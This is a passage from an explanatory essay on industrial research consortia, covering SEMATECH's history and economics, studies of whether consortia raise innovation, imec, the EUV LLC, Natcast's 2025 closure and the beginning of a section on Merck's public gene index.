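The holdback gave SEMATECH members an exclusive year to buy machines. Rodgers told Reason that in 1989 a supplier called Westech refused to let Cypress engineers see a machine in a back room. He said he learned why a year later, when he was an expert witness in a court case in which SEMATECH claimed to be a charity exempt from local taxes. During the case he saw a contract that required Westech to withhold equipment from non-members for a year.

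SEMATECH admitted to these contracts, and its spokesman defended them by saying that members had paid for the technology and should get to use it first. But the public was paying nearly half, and the rule shut out American companies as well as Japanese ones. SEMATECH dropped the exclusive year in 1991. GAO attributes the change to the suppliers' need for customers around the world and does not mention Rodgers's complaint.

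Rodgers used "kickback" to mean the machines that SEMATECH placed in members' factories. In one project, Intel received the use of a $1.5 million etching machine, $700,000 towards installing it and $1.2 million for evaluating it. Together these were worth 23 percent of Intel's annual dues.

This charge is weaker, because members did real testing in return and had to buy the machine or give it back at the end. By the end of 1991 SEMATECH had spent $31.3 million on equipment in members' factories, about 4 percent of what members and governments had contributed. Still, only members could get this work, and they could buy the machines second-hand afterwards.

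GAO interviewed executives at ten chipmakers outside the consortium, including Cypress. Most said their main reason for not joining was that they were too small to afford the $1 million minimum. The companies had generally benefited only slightly, if at all, but five of the ten executives thought SEMATECH was improving the American industry's competitive position at least moderately.

SEMATECH replied that its dues kept large members from dominating the consortium, since small members had the same vote and access, but this did not help companies that could not afford to join. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership that would give small companies access to part of the programme. The president of VLSI Research worried instead about free-riding by outsiders.

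Reason also argued that SEMATECH was backing the wrong part of the industry. American chipmakers were recovering through complex logic chips, where clever design mattered more than efficient manufacturing, and many of the successful companies were new and small. This argument had some merit, although Intel, the most successful maker of logic chips, was a SEMATECH member. Rodgers has since added that Nvidia and Broadcom became the world's most valuable chip companies without joining SEMATECH or manufacturing chips. That is a good argument against treating manufacturing as the key to the whole industry, but it doesn't show that SEMATECH failed to help the companies that did make chips.

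Three founders withdrew, LSI Logic and Micron in 1992 and Harris in 1993. LSI Logic and Harris told GAO that they had joined to improve their yields and cut costs through better manufacturing methods, and were less interested in helping suppliers develop new machines. SEMATECH's change of purpose had allowed the other members to cooperate but removed what these two wanted. AT&T had also bought NCR, so ten of the original members remained. Moore regretted that essentially no new American companies had joined.

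### Giving up the subsidy

Congress had planned to fund SEMATECH for five years, until 1992. DARPA then wanted to phase out the dedicated grant, providing $80 million in 1993 and afterwards making SEMATECH compete with companies and universities for project money. SEMATECH objected that this would push it towards research that would take ten years to reach factories, when its members wanted results in two or three.

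SEMATECH also said it could not meet its goals on less than $200 million a year. Ten of its twelve remaining members indicated they would not pay more to replace lost federal money. Motorola was more relaxed and said the members would find a solution.

GAO pointed out that nobody had set criteria for ending the grant. It suggested options such as reducing the government's share each year or stopping once American manufacturers had caught up with Japan. SEMATECH's officials proposed continuing the grant until one of the largest members left because it was no longer getting enough out of the consortium.

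In the end the government paid for four more years. Moore said the industry then decided it would not be appropriate to ask for more, which surprised people in Washington, "where programs seem to have a life of their own". The consortium had said by July 1995 that it planned to stop seeking federal money, and GAO's *SEMATECH Enhanced Disclosure* (1995) noted that month that the change would significantly affect its revenues.

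The decision may have been less of a sacrifice than it appears in Moore's account, because SEMATECH might not have received the money if it had asked. American chipmakers and their suppliers were doing better by then, and Congress had become more sceptical of programmes for particular industries, as Ham and colleagues note.

Federal funding ended in 1996, after the government had contributed about $850 million and the members together had contributed about the same amount. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired the session at which Moore spoke, thought SEMATECH would probably not have formed without the government, because federal involvement made most companies feel that they could not risk being left out.

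## Do consortia make their members more innovative? The economic evidence

SEMATECH's members kept paying after the federal subsidy ended, so most of them presumably thought it was worth the money. But it may have saved them money on research they would have done anyway without making them more innovative. Economists have tried to determine whether consortia increase innovation, first in theory and then by comparing members with other companies.

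### What theory predicts

Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin's 1988 paper, *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, presents an influential model in which two companies sell the same product. Each company first decides how much research to do, and then how much to produce. They may cooperate on research, but they always compete over sales.

The price is P = a − b(q₁ + q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are the amounts the two companies produce, so the price falls as they produce more. Research lowers production costs. If company i does an amount of research xᵢ and its rival does xⱼ, company i's cost per unit is A − xᵢ − βxⱼ, where β measures the spillover. If β is 0, the rival's research doesn't help company i, and if β is 1, it helps as much as company i's own. Doing an amount x of research costs γx²/2, so doing twice as much costs four times as much.

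Once the research is done, each company chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. Company i then produces

qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

and earns bqᵢ² before paying for its research. The model's main result comes from the term 2β − 1. Research by a rival lowers company i's costs, which helps it, but also makes the rival a stronger competitor, which hurts it. A company's output depends twice as much on its own costs as on its rival's, so the help outweighs the harm when 2β is more than 1, which means a spillover above one half.

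Companies that decide separately ignore their effect on each other. Each does research until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which gives

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they choose their research together to maximise their combined profit, the result is

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

With b = 1, γ = 2 and a − A = 10, cooperation has these effects:

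| Spillover β | Research per company, deciding separately | Research per company, deciding jointly | Effect of cooperation on the price | Effect on each company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | up 0.84 | up 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | none | none |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | down 1.64 | up 1.20 |

Cooperation cuts each company's research by 40 percent when β is 0.2, because that research mainly hurts the other company, and raises it by 78 percent when β is 0.8, because the research then mainly helps the other company.

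The companies earn more by cooperating in both cases, but customers pay more in the first. A consortium's popularity with its members is therefore weak evidence that it benefits anyone else.

A consortium can also raise the spillover by making its members share their results. If they share everything, so that β is 1, but each still decides how much research to contribute, each contributes only 1.43 because it gets the other's results free. Unit costs then fall by 2.86, less than the 3.16 they would fall if the companies worked separately with β at 0.2. If the companies share everything and also agree on their contributions, each contributes 4 and unit costs fall by 8.

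Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, draw the same lesson from related models. A joint venture produces the smallest amount of useful research when members choose their own contributions, and the largest when they commit to them together. This supports fixed dues and long notice periods, both of which SEMATECH had. But SEMATECH's members cooperated on some projects while competing on others, many chipmakers stayed out, and the government paid nearly half the cost. The standard models mostly omit these complications, so we can't use them to predict whether SEMATECH would raise or lower the amount of research.

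### What SEMATECH was worth to its members

One way to value a consortium is to ask its members, as Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan did for a sample of SEMATECH projects finished by April 1993. They calculated the members' internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the benefits would just repay the investment.

The calculation depended on the members' answers. According to Flamm and Wang, the companies had never tracked their benefits consistently, so even those that gave a number were partly guessing. Link and colleagues counted the benefit as zero when a company would not guess, so they thought they had probably underestimated the return. They did not try to measure what SEMATECH was worth to customers or to other chipmakers, or whether it changed how much research the members did themselves.

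Few other consortia have been studied even this closely. Link and Finan noted in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* that there were few detailed case studies of members' returns, although American consortia had multiplied since the 1984 antitrust law.

The companies' own estimates of the benefits are very high. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) cites a 1992 press report that Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, in return for about $17 million a year. Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model* reports that years later a SEMATECH strategist, Randy Goodall, claimed members were getting an annual return of 540 percent. Such figures depend on what the companies think would have happened without the consortium. Japanese yields were also rising in these years, so a chipmaker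 that credited SEMATECH with all its improvement would be overstating the consortium's effect.

In a 1996 doctoral thesis, John Horrigan avoided relying on members' guesses by measuring how share prices reacted when SEMATECH announced technical progress. Flamm and Wang report that the announcements strongly raised the value of members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. They had little effect on companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and Texas Instruments. Some non-members seemed to gain a little too.

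This pattern makes economic sense because, if all the leading chipmakers can produce more cheaply, competition forces them to pass much of the saving on to their customers. The gains to non-members suggest that some of the benefit spilled over beyond the consortium. Still, share prices reflect only what investors expected at the time, and it is a little surprising that one technical announcement could noticeably move the value of a company as large as IBM.

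### Did members do less research?

Irwin and Klenow compared members with non-members to test two explanations of SEMATECH's purpose. The "commitment" hypothesis is that members use the consortium to commit each other to funding research that helps them all, so their total research spending should rise, but by no more than their dues of about 1 percent of chip sales. The "sharing" hypothesis is that they use it to avoid repeating each other's work, so their total research spending should fall.

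The difference affected the case for the subsidy. Under the commitment hypothesis, the temptation to free-ride is a reason to spend public money. If members are only avoiding duplication, Irwin and Klenow argued, they have every reason to set up the consortium and pay for it themselves.

The study used the published accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993. It covered only companies whose main business was chips, so it included only six of SEMATECH's fourteen founders: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. It left out IBM, Hewlett-Packard and the other large users of their own chips, the members that gained most in Horrigan's study.

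The six members spent an average of 10.5 percent of their sales on research before 1988 and 11.4 percent afterwards. The average for non-members rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. Part of this increase may have come from new companies that spent heavily on research before they had many sales. Irwin and Klenow therefore allowed for each company's usual level of spending, its age, its spending in the previous year and conditions across the industry. They estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales.

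Using 1.4 percent as a typical figure, they calculated that the six would have spent about $2.5 billion on research in 1991 without SEMATECH, instead of $2.2 billion. The spending figures include SEMATECH dues, so a member that paid 1 percent of its sales in dues must have cut its other research by about 2.4 percent of sales, or $2.40 for each dollar of dues.

Irwin and Klenow also asked all fourteen current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their research budgets. Of the five that replied, three said it had made no difference to the total, and two said it had let them spend less by making their research more efficient. None reported spending more, which fits the sharing hypothesis, though five answers are weak evidence.

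### The re-examination

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. They found two errors in the published table: research as a share of sales was mixed up with research as a share of assets, and a decimal point was in the wrong place. Irwin and Klenow had calculated the effect twice, first counting every company equally and then giving more weight to companies with more assets. With the asset weighting, the corrected estimate for the full period was a fall in research spending of 1.53 percent of sales. With equal weighting, the published fall of 1.04 percent shrank to 0.01 percent, which is practically zero.

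The comparison group was also poor. Only 11 of the 71 companies were chipmakers with a broad range of products, including all six members. Many of the others made specialised chips, designed chips without manufacturing them, or made simple components such as single transistors. Twelve were not directly involved in making semiconductors. It isn't obvious that research at companies like those shows what Intel would have done without SEMATECH.

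When Flamm and Wang compared the members only with other broad chipmakers, the estimated fall in research spending was 0.2 percent of sales with equal weights and 1.3 percent with companies weighted by size. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. After Flamm and Wang added more companies and extended the data to 1998, membership appeared to raise research spending among the broad chipmakers by 1.2 percent of sales with equal weights, but to lower it by 2.3 percent with weights for size. Because the direction of the effect depends on the weighting, we can't conclude much about the typical member. The largest members may have cut back while the smaller ones did not, but with so few companies this could easily be chance.

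Flamm and Wang also tried a method that is less prone to bias when a company's spending depends on its spending the year before, but the margins of error became so wide that most of the estimates were useless. They usually found a small rise in research spending among the equipment and materials suppliers that worked with SEMATECH, but this could have been due to chance.

They concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending "somewhat", but warned readers not to put much faith in the numbers. This seems about right. Most of the weighted estimates suggest a reduction, but the often-quoted $300 million figure is much more precise than the evidence supports.

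### Efficiency or slack

Even if members did spend less on research, this could be good or bad. If a consortium tests a machine once, instead of fourteen members each spending $1 million on the same test, research spending falls by $13 million and the members learn just as much. But spending would also fall if the companies used the consortium to agree, openly or not, to compete less on research. The model predicts this when spillovers are low, and customers end up paying more.

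Flamm and Wang therefore reject the inference that lower spending supports the sharing hypothesis. Irwin and Klenow had assumed that companies committing to joint research would do more of it, but such companies may do less if the spillovers are small.

Flamm and Wang also show how sharing can increase research spending. Suppose that before a company can develop its own product it must do preliminary work costing 60, and that the product then costs another 60 to develop and earns 100. No company will start, because it would lose 20. If two companies share the preliminary work instead of duplicating it, each pays 30 plus 60 and makes a profit of 10. Each now spends 90 on research that it would not have done alone. Irwin and Klenow's prediction depends on SEMATECH's research replacing the members' own, and they acknowledged that the analysis gets more complicated if the two kinds of research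 support each other.

Economists can't tell efficiency from slack without knowing what the research produced. Irwin and Klenow looked at labour productivity, but it varied so much from year to year that they called their results uninformative. Their estimates of SEMATECH's effect ranged from a slight fall in productivity growth to a rise of almost 6 percentage points a year, with wide margins of error.

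The results for profits are clearer. SEMATECH members' profit as a share of sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to non-members'. That is several times the estimated saving on research, so the saving can't explain most of the rise. SEMATECH also started at about the same time as a fall in the dollar, a trade agreement that limited Japanese competition, and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors. These changes may have helped the large members more than the small specialised companies in the comparison. Even if membership did raise profits, that would not rule out slack, because in the model companies profit from cooperating whether research rises or falls.

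Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* used the study to dispute the General Accounting Office's favourable verdict on SEMATECH. But the spending figures alone don't show that the subsidy was a mistake. Flamm and Wang cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that, even if no knowledge leaks out, an inventor who can't charge each customer a different price won't collect the full value of the invention, and so may do too little research. Whether the subsidy was justified depends on what SEMATECH was worth to everyone, including chip buyers and non-members. Irwin and Klenow themselves said that working this out would take much more evidence.

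### What patents show about Japanese consortia

SEMATECH was a single consortium, and much else was changing in the chip industry at the time. Japan offers a larger sample. Mariko Sakakibara identified 237 government-sponsored consortia there from 1959 to 1992, with 1,171 participating companies, many of which joined several.

*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that participating companies often spent more on research and got more out of it. Part of the gain came from knowledge passing between members. The results held after accounting for the possibility that productive companies joined more consortia.

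This rise in spending contrasts with SEMATECH, where spending probably fell. Mariko Sakakibara's distinction between two reasons for joining a consortium may explain the difference. Companies that join to share costs can spend less. Those that join to learn skills they lack, perhaps before entering a new business, may have to spend more, because a company needs capable researchers of its own to use what others know. In a survey of Japanese participants, Sakakibara found that cost-sharing mattered more when the members had similar abilities or the project was large. SEMATECH's work on testing and improving machines that all its members bought looks like cost-sharing.

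In 2002 Branstetter and Sakakibara published *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, a study of what makes some consortia more successful than others. They had usable data on about 145 consortia from 1980 to 1992. Officials at the Japanese patent office matched each consortium's goals to categories of patents. The economists then counted each member's patents in those categories before, during and after the project, and compared them with the patents of similar companies that had not joined.

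In the year a consortium began, its members filed roughly 60 percent more patents in its field than the comparison companies, even after allowing for their earlier patents and research budgets. But the consortium can hardly have caused that gap within its first few months. Much of it probably existed because the companies that joined were already strong in the field or about to expand in it.

This selection problem affects every study of this kind. Governments and consortia look for capable members, and capable companies get more out of joining. Mariko Sakakibara found that Japanese companies were more likely to take part if they had strong research and had been in earlier consortia. Irwin and Klenow tried to get around the problem at SEMATECH by using company size to predict which companies would join, but size predicted membership too weakly to help much.

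In their strictest test, Branstetter and Sakakibara compared changes in patenting between members and non-members, which removes any differences between companies that stay the same over time. Members still did better, but only by about 5 percent. This is the most believable estimate of the overall effect, though it could be too high if companies joined when they were already planning more research in the field.

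Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation. Many Japanese consortia had to own the patents that came directly from their research, so a company that made a useful discovery had a reason to wait until the consortium ended and then patent it alone. The data are consistent with companies doing this, since the members' lead over other companies shrank from the fourth to the eighth year, when most projects were finishing, and then grew again. But the companies may just have needed time to build on what they had learned.

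A count of patents also gives a trivial improvement the same weight as a major invention. Branstetter and Sakakibara partly corrected for this by also counting US patents, since a Japanese company would usually pay for translation and a second application only if an idea looked promising. Another option is to count how often later patents cite an invention. But a company may never patent a better way of running a factory, because it would rather keep the method secret. A consortium with a no-patent policy, as some in the drug industry have, would score zero however much its results helped its members.

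### Which consortia did better

The 2002 study is more useful for comparing consortia with each other, because the same company often belonged to several. If Hitachi did well in one consortium and badly in another, the difference can't be due to Hitachi being a good company.

Branstetter and Sakakibara measured how similar members' technologies were by comparing the fields in which they held patents, assuming that knowledge passes more easily between companies working on similar things. They measured rivalry by counting how often members competed in 591 product markets. In theory, consortia work best when members have similar technology but little rivalry, such as a maker of memory chips and a maker of car sensors that both need to etch silicon but have no customers in common.

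The results for closeness agreed with the theory. When a consortium's members were one standard deviation closer in technology than average (a typical difference between consortia), each company gained about 14 percent more American patents in the field. This result held in every test. A one standard deviation increase in product rivalry reduced the gain by about 8 percent, but this effect was not distinguishable from chance in the strictest test. The researchers suspected that their measure of rivalry was less accurate, so the study doesn't show that rivalry is harmless.

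Basic research seemed to matter even more. The evidence comes from a survey of 53 consortia, in which research managers placed their project on a scale from basic to applied and said how ambitious it was. A typical difference toward the basic end went with about 38 percent more patents. In theory, this is because even close rivals have little to fight over when a product is still far away. However, the managers answered when the projects were over or nearly over, and one of the questions was about the outcome. A manager whose project had gone well may have remembered it as more ambitious than it was.

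SEMATECH did mostly applied research. About 80 percent of its research money went to projects meant to give usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Patents are a particularly bad way to judge such work, because a consortium that finds out which etching machine breaks down least often can save its members a lot of money without inventing anything. The Japanese results are therefore weak evidence that SEMATECH's applied focus was a mistake.

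In the survey, consortia that did more of their work centrally, for example in a joint laboratory, did not do noticeably better than those that left it to members' own laboratories. Including companies from many different industries did not clearly help either.

The size of the budget made surprisingly little difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara concluded that a consortium's design probably matters more than its money, so a well-designed one might do good with a modest subsidy. But the budget figures were rough, because the researchers usually had to assume that the money was divided equally between companies and years. Company interviews also showed that when a technology looked commercially promising, members often ran their own parallel projects to get ahead when the consortium ended. Nobody could measure that spending, and it may have produced some of the patents that seem to show a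 consortium's success.

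## Chip consortia after SEMATECH's subsidy ended, 1996–2026

SEMATECH began admitting foreign companies shortly before it lost its federal grant. In 1995 it set up a subsidiary to prepare the industry for larger silicon wafers. The first international members, including Philips, STMicroelectronics, Hyundai and TSMC, joined in 1996, according to the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003). By 2000 SEMATECH was a single global consortium, according to gasworld's *SEMATECH Celebrates 25 Years*.

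The new members' dues replaced only part of the federal money, so SEMATECH had to shrink, according to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a think-tank study of SEMATECH's lessons for later policy. Excluding foreign companies had not worked especially well either. SEMATECH had invested $75 million in the American equipment maker GCA, which closed anyway.

Wafer size was a good subject for a global consortium. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimetre one, so a factory gets more than twice as many chips from each wafer, but nearly every machine in the factory has to change to handle the larger size. Gordon Moore of Intel said the industry had to move in "lock step", because suppliers could not afford to develop separate generations of equipment for both sizes. Some suppliers complained that SEMATECH had started too early, since they had invested in 300-millimetre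 machines before chipmakers were ready to buy them. When the timetable the chipmakers had agreed on slipped, suppliers bore much of the cost.

### The technology roadmap

The industry's roadmap extended this kind of coordination to most of the machines and materials in a chip factory. The American chip industry's trade association published a national version in the early 1990s. By the end of the decade, trade associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had joined, and it became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. SEMATECH did much to start the roadmap, according to CSIS.

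Working groups of engineers from chipmakers, suppliers and universities first projected how small the parts of a chip would need to be in each of the next fifteen years or so. They then worked out what this required of each manufacturing step. For example, if circuit lines shrank by 30 percent, a machine would have to align each layer of the chip more accurately with the one below. The groups put these requirements in tables, with a column for each year, and coloured the entries by difficulty, using red where nobody knew of a solution that would work in a factory.

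A supplier could therefore see what its customers would need, and when, without negotiating with each of them. Rivals could agree on the tables because the tables listed targets but not how any company planned to meet them. They published the tables because a chipmaker benefits when any supplier works on the right problem. The roadmap did not oblige anyone to buy anything, so a supplier could meet a target on time and find that its customers had changed their minds.

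Chipmakers tended to treat the dates as a minimum and tried to beat them. CSIS credits SEMATECH with helping the industry shorten the time between chip generations from three years to two, though competition would also have pushed chipmakers to do this.

A shared forecast can also mislead many companies. IBM's Michael Polcari told the National Research Council's symposium that many people expected chipmakers to keep moving to shorter wavelengths of light until they reached 157 nanometres. SEMATECH supported work on 157-nanometre light, but chipmakers never used it in production. They found they could draw finer patterns with the 193-nanometre light they already had by putting water between the lens and the wafer.

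The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016. By then only a handful of companies still made the most advanced chips, and they could tell their suppliers directly what they wanted. The shared target was also disappearing. For decades almost everyone had wanted smaller transistors, but shrinking them had become so difficult that progress depended increasingly on new materials, new structures and ways of stacking chips, and companies chose different combinations. The engineering society IEEE started a successor that covered whole computer systems as well as chips.

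### Why SEMATECH lost its members

In 2002 New York State became SEMATECH's new public funder. According to NY CREATES, which owns the Albany laboratories, the state agreed to put $210 million over five years into a research programme in Albany, while SEMATECH and its members put in $193 million. A $600 million agreement followed in 2007, when SEMATECH had 15 member companies and was still based in Texas (*Chip Consortium Plans $600M UAlbany Expansion*, 2007). SEMATECH later moved its headquarters to Albany.

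Intel confirmed in March 2015 that it had left SEMATECH. Samsung and TSMC followed, and in May the State University of New York's Polytechnic Institute absorbed what remained, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor R&D Crisis?*. Companies would now sign up for individual projects instead of belonging to a consortium they ran.

Mergers and rising costs had left far fewer companies making advanced chips. In SemiWiki's *Rumor that Intel has quit Sematech confirmed by website?*, the analyst Robert Maire argued that pooling research made sense when there were 50 to 100 chip companies, but less so when three or four giants could each spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a project. The ten largest chipmakers spent $31.8 billion on research in 2014. Intel had also been paying more to SEMATECH than any other member, and Maire doubted that it was getting its money's worth.

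Consolidation can't be the whole explanation, because Intel, Samsung and TSMC all still belonged to SEMATECH's Belgian rival, imec. It may have persuaded them to support one general research centre instead of two, but it doesn't explain why they left SEMATECH rather than imec. An unnamed former member told Semiconductor Engineering that SEMATECH's companies lost much of their authority when it came to depend on New York State, and that collaboration then stalled. This is only one person's account, but it is plausible, because a state government pays for a research centre partly to bring jobs and laboratories to a particular city, which is of little interest to a chipmaker in Taiwan.

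CSIS blames the earlier loss of federal money for SEMATECH's long-term weakness. The two accounts are compatible, since a consortium short of money had less power to refuse New York's terms. Still, SEMATECH lasted almost twenty years without the federal subsidy, about twice as long as it had with it.

The companies' next attempt at a common wafer size also failed. Intel, Samsung and TSMC belonged to a separate consortium in Albany for 450-millimetre wafers, but by 2015 the industry had postponed the change indefinitely. The gain in area would have been the same as before, but fewer chipmakers were left to buy the new machines and repay suppliers for developing them.

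### The EUV LLC: a private consortium with one task

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography draws chip patterns with light of a much shorter wavelength, 13.5 nanometres. Almost everything absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. American national laboratories did much of the early research, but by 1996 they were losing their federal funding for it.

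Intel responded in 1997 by forming a company, the EUV LLC, with Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices. Other chipmakers, including IBM, joined later. The members paid three national laboratories about $250 million to continue the work and build a prototype, which the laboratories completed in 2001. In return, the company received commercial rights to the laboratories' lithography inventions, which it could license to machine makers.

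This consortium was much simpler than SEMATECH. It had a few members and one goal, and it didn't need a permanent budget or a research agenda everybody could accept. Its funding was private, but its research also drew on public laboratories and the knowledge they had already built up.

But the prototype was far from ready for factory use. By 2015 the industry had spent between $14 billion and $21 billion on EUV and still could not use it commercially, according to analysts cited by Semiconductor Engineering. The EUV LLC had contributed less than 2 percent of that. The Dutch company ASML did most of the later development with its own suppliers. It needed its customers' help again in 2012, when Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in it and contributed to its research costs. Chipmakers began high-volume production with EUV around 2019.

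The EUV LLC's members got the technology they wanted, but ASML is now the only company that sells EUV machines. The American government had been reluctant to let Japan's Nikon and Canon use the laboratories' research, and ASML bought the American licensee, Silicon Valley Group, in 2001. This was a poor return for the United States on an American invention, but probably still a good one for the chipmakers, because they make their profits from chips.

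### imec, the design that lasted

The Flemish regional government founded imec in Leuven in 1984 and initially paid all its costs. By 2024, companies provided 75 percent of its budget, according to *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025). In its profile, imec says it has more than 600 industry partners and values its main 300-millimetre pilot line, a small-scale factory for research, at €2.5 billion. In 2015, Maire suggested that imec might end up like SEMATECH.

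Imec is an independent non-profit institute and, unlike SEMATECH, does not belong to its partners. It sells places in research programmes through a separate contract with each company. A company generally pays an entry fee for access to what imec already knows about the subject, then an annual fee for as long as it takes part. Partners also contribute staff, materials and know-how (The Republic of Agora, 2024). A company can leave one programme without leaving the others, so a disagreement over one topic is less likely to break up the whole institute.

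The rules on intellectual property have three layers:

| Type of knowledge | Who owns it | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| imec's background | imec | Partners in the programme, under a non-exclusive licence |
| Results of the shared programme | imec, or imec together with a partner that helped produce them | All partners in the programme |
| Results of a separate project for one company | Usually that company | That company |

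The Industrial Affiliation Program at imec aims to prevent partners from blocking one another while still giving each some results of its own, according to Ryckaert and Van den Broeck (2008), in *IMEC Industrial Affiliation Program (IIAP) as IPR model*. If two rival chipmakers join a programme on a new type of transistor, both may use imec's earlier work and the programme's results, and neither can stop the other from doing so. If one of them then pays imec to adapt the transistor to its own manufacturing process, it can keep that result to itself, while its rival may pay for a different adaptation. The shared results are available only to members, although imec's researchers can publish some of their work.

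SEMATECH's members would not share their manufacturing processes with each other, which ended its plan for a common production line. Companies at imec don't have to share theirs, because the institute develops its own process on its pilot line and partners take what they can use in their own operations.

Imec relies on governments somewhat more than the figure of 75 percent from industry suggests. The European Union and national and regional governments agreed to pay for more than half of its newest pilot line, NanoIC, which is for chips beyond the 2-nanometre generation. Companies will pay to use an advanced research factory, but even in a rich industry they seem unwilling to build one for everyone to use.

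### Natcast and the National Semiconductor Technology Center

The United States tried to create something similar through the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $11 billion for chip research. Congress required the Commerce Department to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center, run as a consortium of companies and public bodies. The Biden administration gave the job, and up to $7.4 billion, to a new non-profit called Natcast.

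Natcast signed up 200 companies and academic institutions as members and planned three shared facilities: an $825 million centre for EUV research in Albany, where SEMATECH had ended up, a prototyping plant in Arizona, and a chip design centre in California. Zhang reports that some of Natcast's planners took imec as their model and hoped Natcast would eventually support itself. The Act provided money for only five years, and CSIS had warned that expecting self-sufficiency after that was a "potentially fatal weakness".

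Howard Lutnick (2025), President Trump's Commerce Secretary, wrote to Natcast in August 2025 that its funding agreement was void. A federal agency may not create a corporation to act on its behalf unless a law specifically allows it, and he argued that the CHIPS Act did not. The Justice Department agreed, though it had informally advised the previous administration that the plan was lawful. Lutnick also objected that former Biden officials held many of Natcast's senior posts. Natcast dismissed its staff and closed in September.

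Natcast's accountability was a real concern because it was going to spend billions of public dollars, and people in both administrations thought the Commerce Department had too little control over it. A former board member told Zhang the opposite, that the department's veto over every programme was excessive. But it should have been possible to give the department more control without closing Natcast and cancelling all three facilities. The change of approach resulted in at least two years of lost planning and $64.1 million in closing costs, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026).

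Natcast's planners had tried to protect it from losing its government funding. Its ten-year agreement with the Commerce Department, signed four days before Trump took office, required the department to pay in advance each year and limited the grounds on which the government could end it. These terms gave Natcast no protection once the department decided that the whole agreement was invalid. Almost all of Natcast's money came from the department, so it could not fund its operations while it contested the decision.

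In January 2025 the Semiconductor Research Corporation, the chip industry's fund for university research, won $285 million to run an institute for computer simulations of chip manufacturing. More than 100 companies and academic institutions joined. The Commerce Department ended the award in December because it did not fit the new administration's priorities. The corporation survived but laid off more than two-thirds of its employees, according to the Government Accountability Office.

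A consortium is in danger when a single funder can stop its work by withdrawing. Public money is not the problem in itself, since imec has depended on it for four decades. But imec's money comes from several governments and hundreds of companies, so it could lose any one of them and continue. SEMATECH survived the end of its federal grant because its members were already paying half the cost and had several years to prepare. Natcast had many members but essentially one source of income, and a longer contract with that source did not make it safer.

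The National Semiconductor Technology Center still exists, at least formally. In April 2026 the Commerce Department released a new charter, under which its own research office runs the center. Members include companies that receive awards, federal agencies and anyone else the office invites. NIST's *Charter of the National Semiconductor Technology Center* (2026) commits no money, and the office can change it at any time. As of May, officials had not yet discussed the center with the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which are supposed to take part. In August GAO recommended that the Commerce Department produce a detailed plan, and the department agreed.

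Meanwhile the department has been giving research money to individual companies, often in exchange for shares. In July it announced plans to put $874 million into seven companies and take a minority stake in each (Nazzaro, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*, 2026). Up to $389 million in awards to four companies followed in October (Evertiq, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*, 2026), and up to $38 million for the quantum-computing company Diraq in November (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*). Some of these projects may produce useful technology sooner than Natcast would have. But this is close to the opposite of precompetitive research, because a government that owns shares in a company has a reason to want that company's results kept from competitors.

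If a later administration wants to revive the consortium, it may struggle to find members. A former Commerce official told Zhang that companies spent years helping to plan Natcast and that many will probably not take part again.

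## Drug companies pay for public gene data, 1994–2003

Chip consortia usually gave their members first use of the results. In the 1990s, several large drug companies instead paid for data on human genes that everyone could use immediately, including competitors that had paid nothing.

The drug companies were worried about much smaller genomics firms. A gene is a stretch of DNA, which is written in four chemical letters, and most genes that interest drug companies carry instructions for making a protein. By the early 1990s, machines could read short pieces of thousands of genes before anyone knew what those genes did. Genomics firms such as Human Genome Sciences and Incyte collected these fragments, applied for patents on them and sold access to their databases. In 1993 the drug company SmithKline Beecham bought privileged access to Human Genome Sciences' data.

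A gene's sequence is only a starting point for a drug company, which still has to work out what the gene's protein does, whether it matters in a disease and which molecules act on it. If another firm owned the sequence, the company might have to pay before it could begin, or negotiate after years of work, when it had the most to lose.

### Merck's public gene index

Merck "startled the pharmaceutical industry" in 1994, according to BioWorld, by giving gene sequences to public databases without restrictions. Merck funded the project, the Merck Gene Index, and Washington University in St. Louis did the sequencing. By 1996 they had deposited 366,592 sequences, which they thought came from 50,605 genes. Researchers later counted fewer than 30,000 human genes, so some fragments that looked like separate genes must have belonged to the same one.

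Merck paid the whole bill itself, so this was not a consortium. It presumably expected to be as good as anyone at turning sequences into drugs, and the index made its rivals' private databases less valuable. Publication also made the fragments harder to patent, because a patent requires something new, but it didn't stop Merck or anyone else from patenting a drug based on them.

### The Bermuda rules

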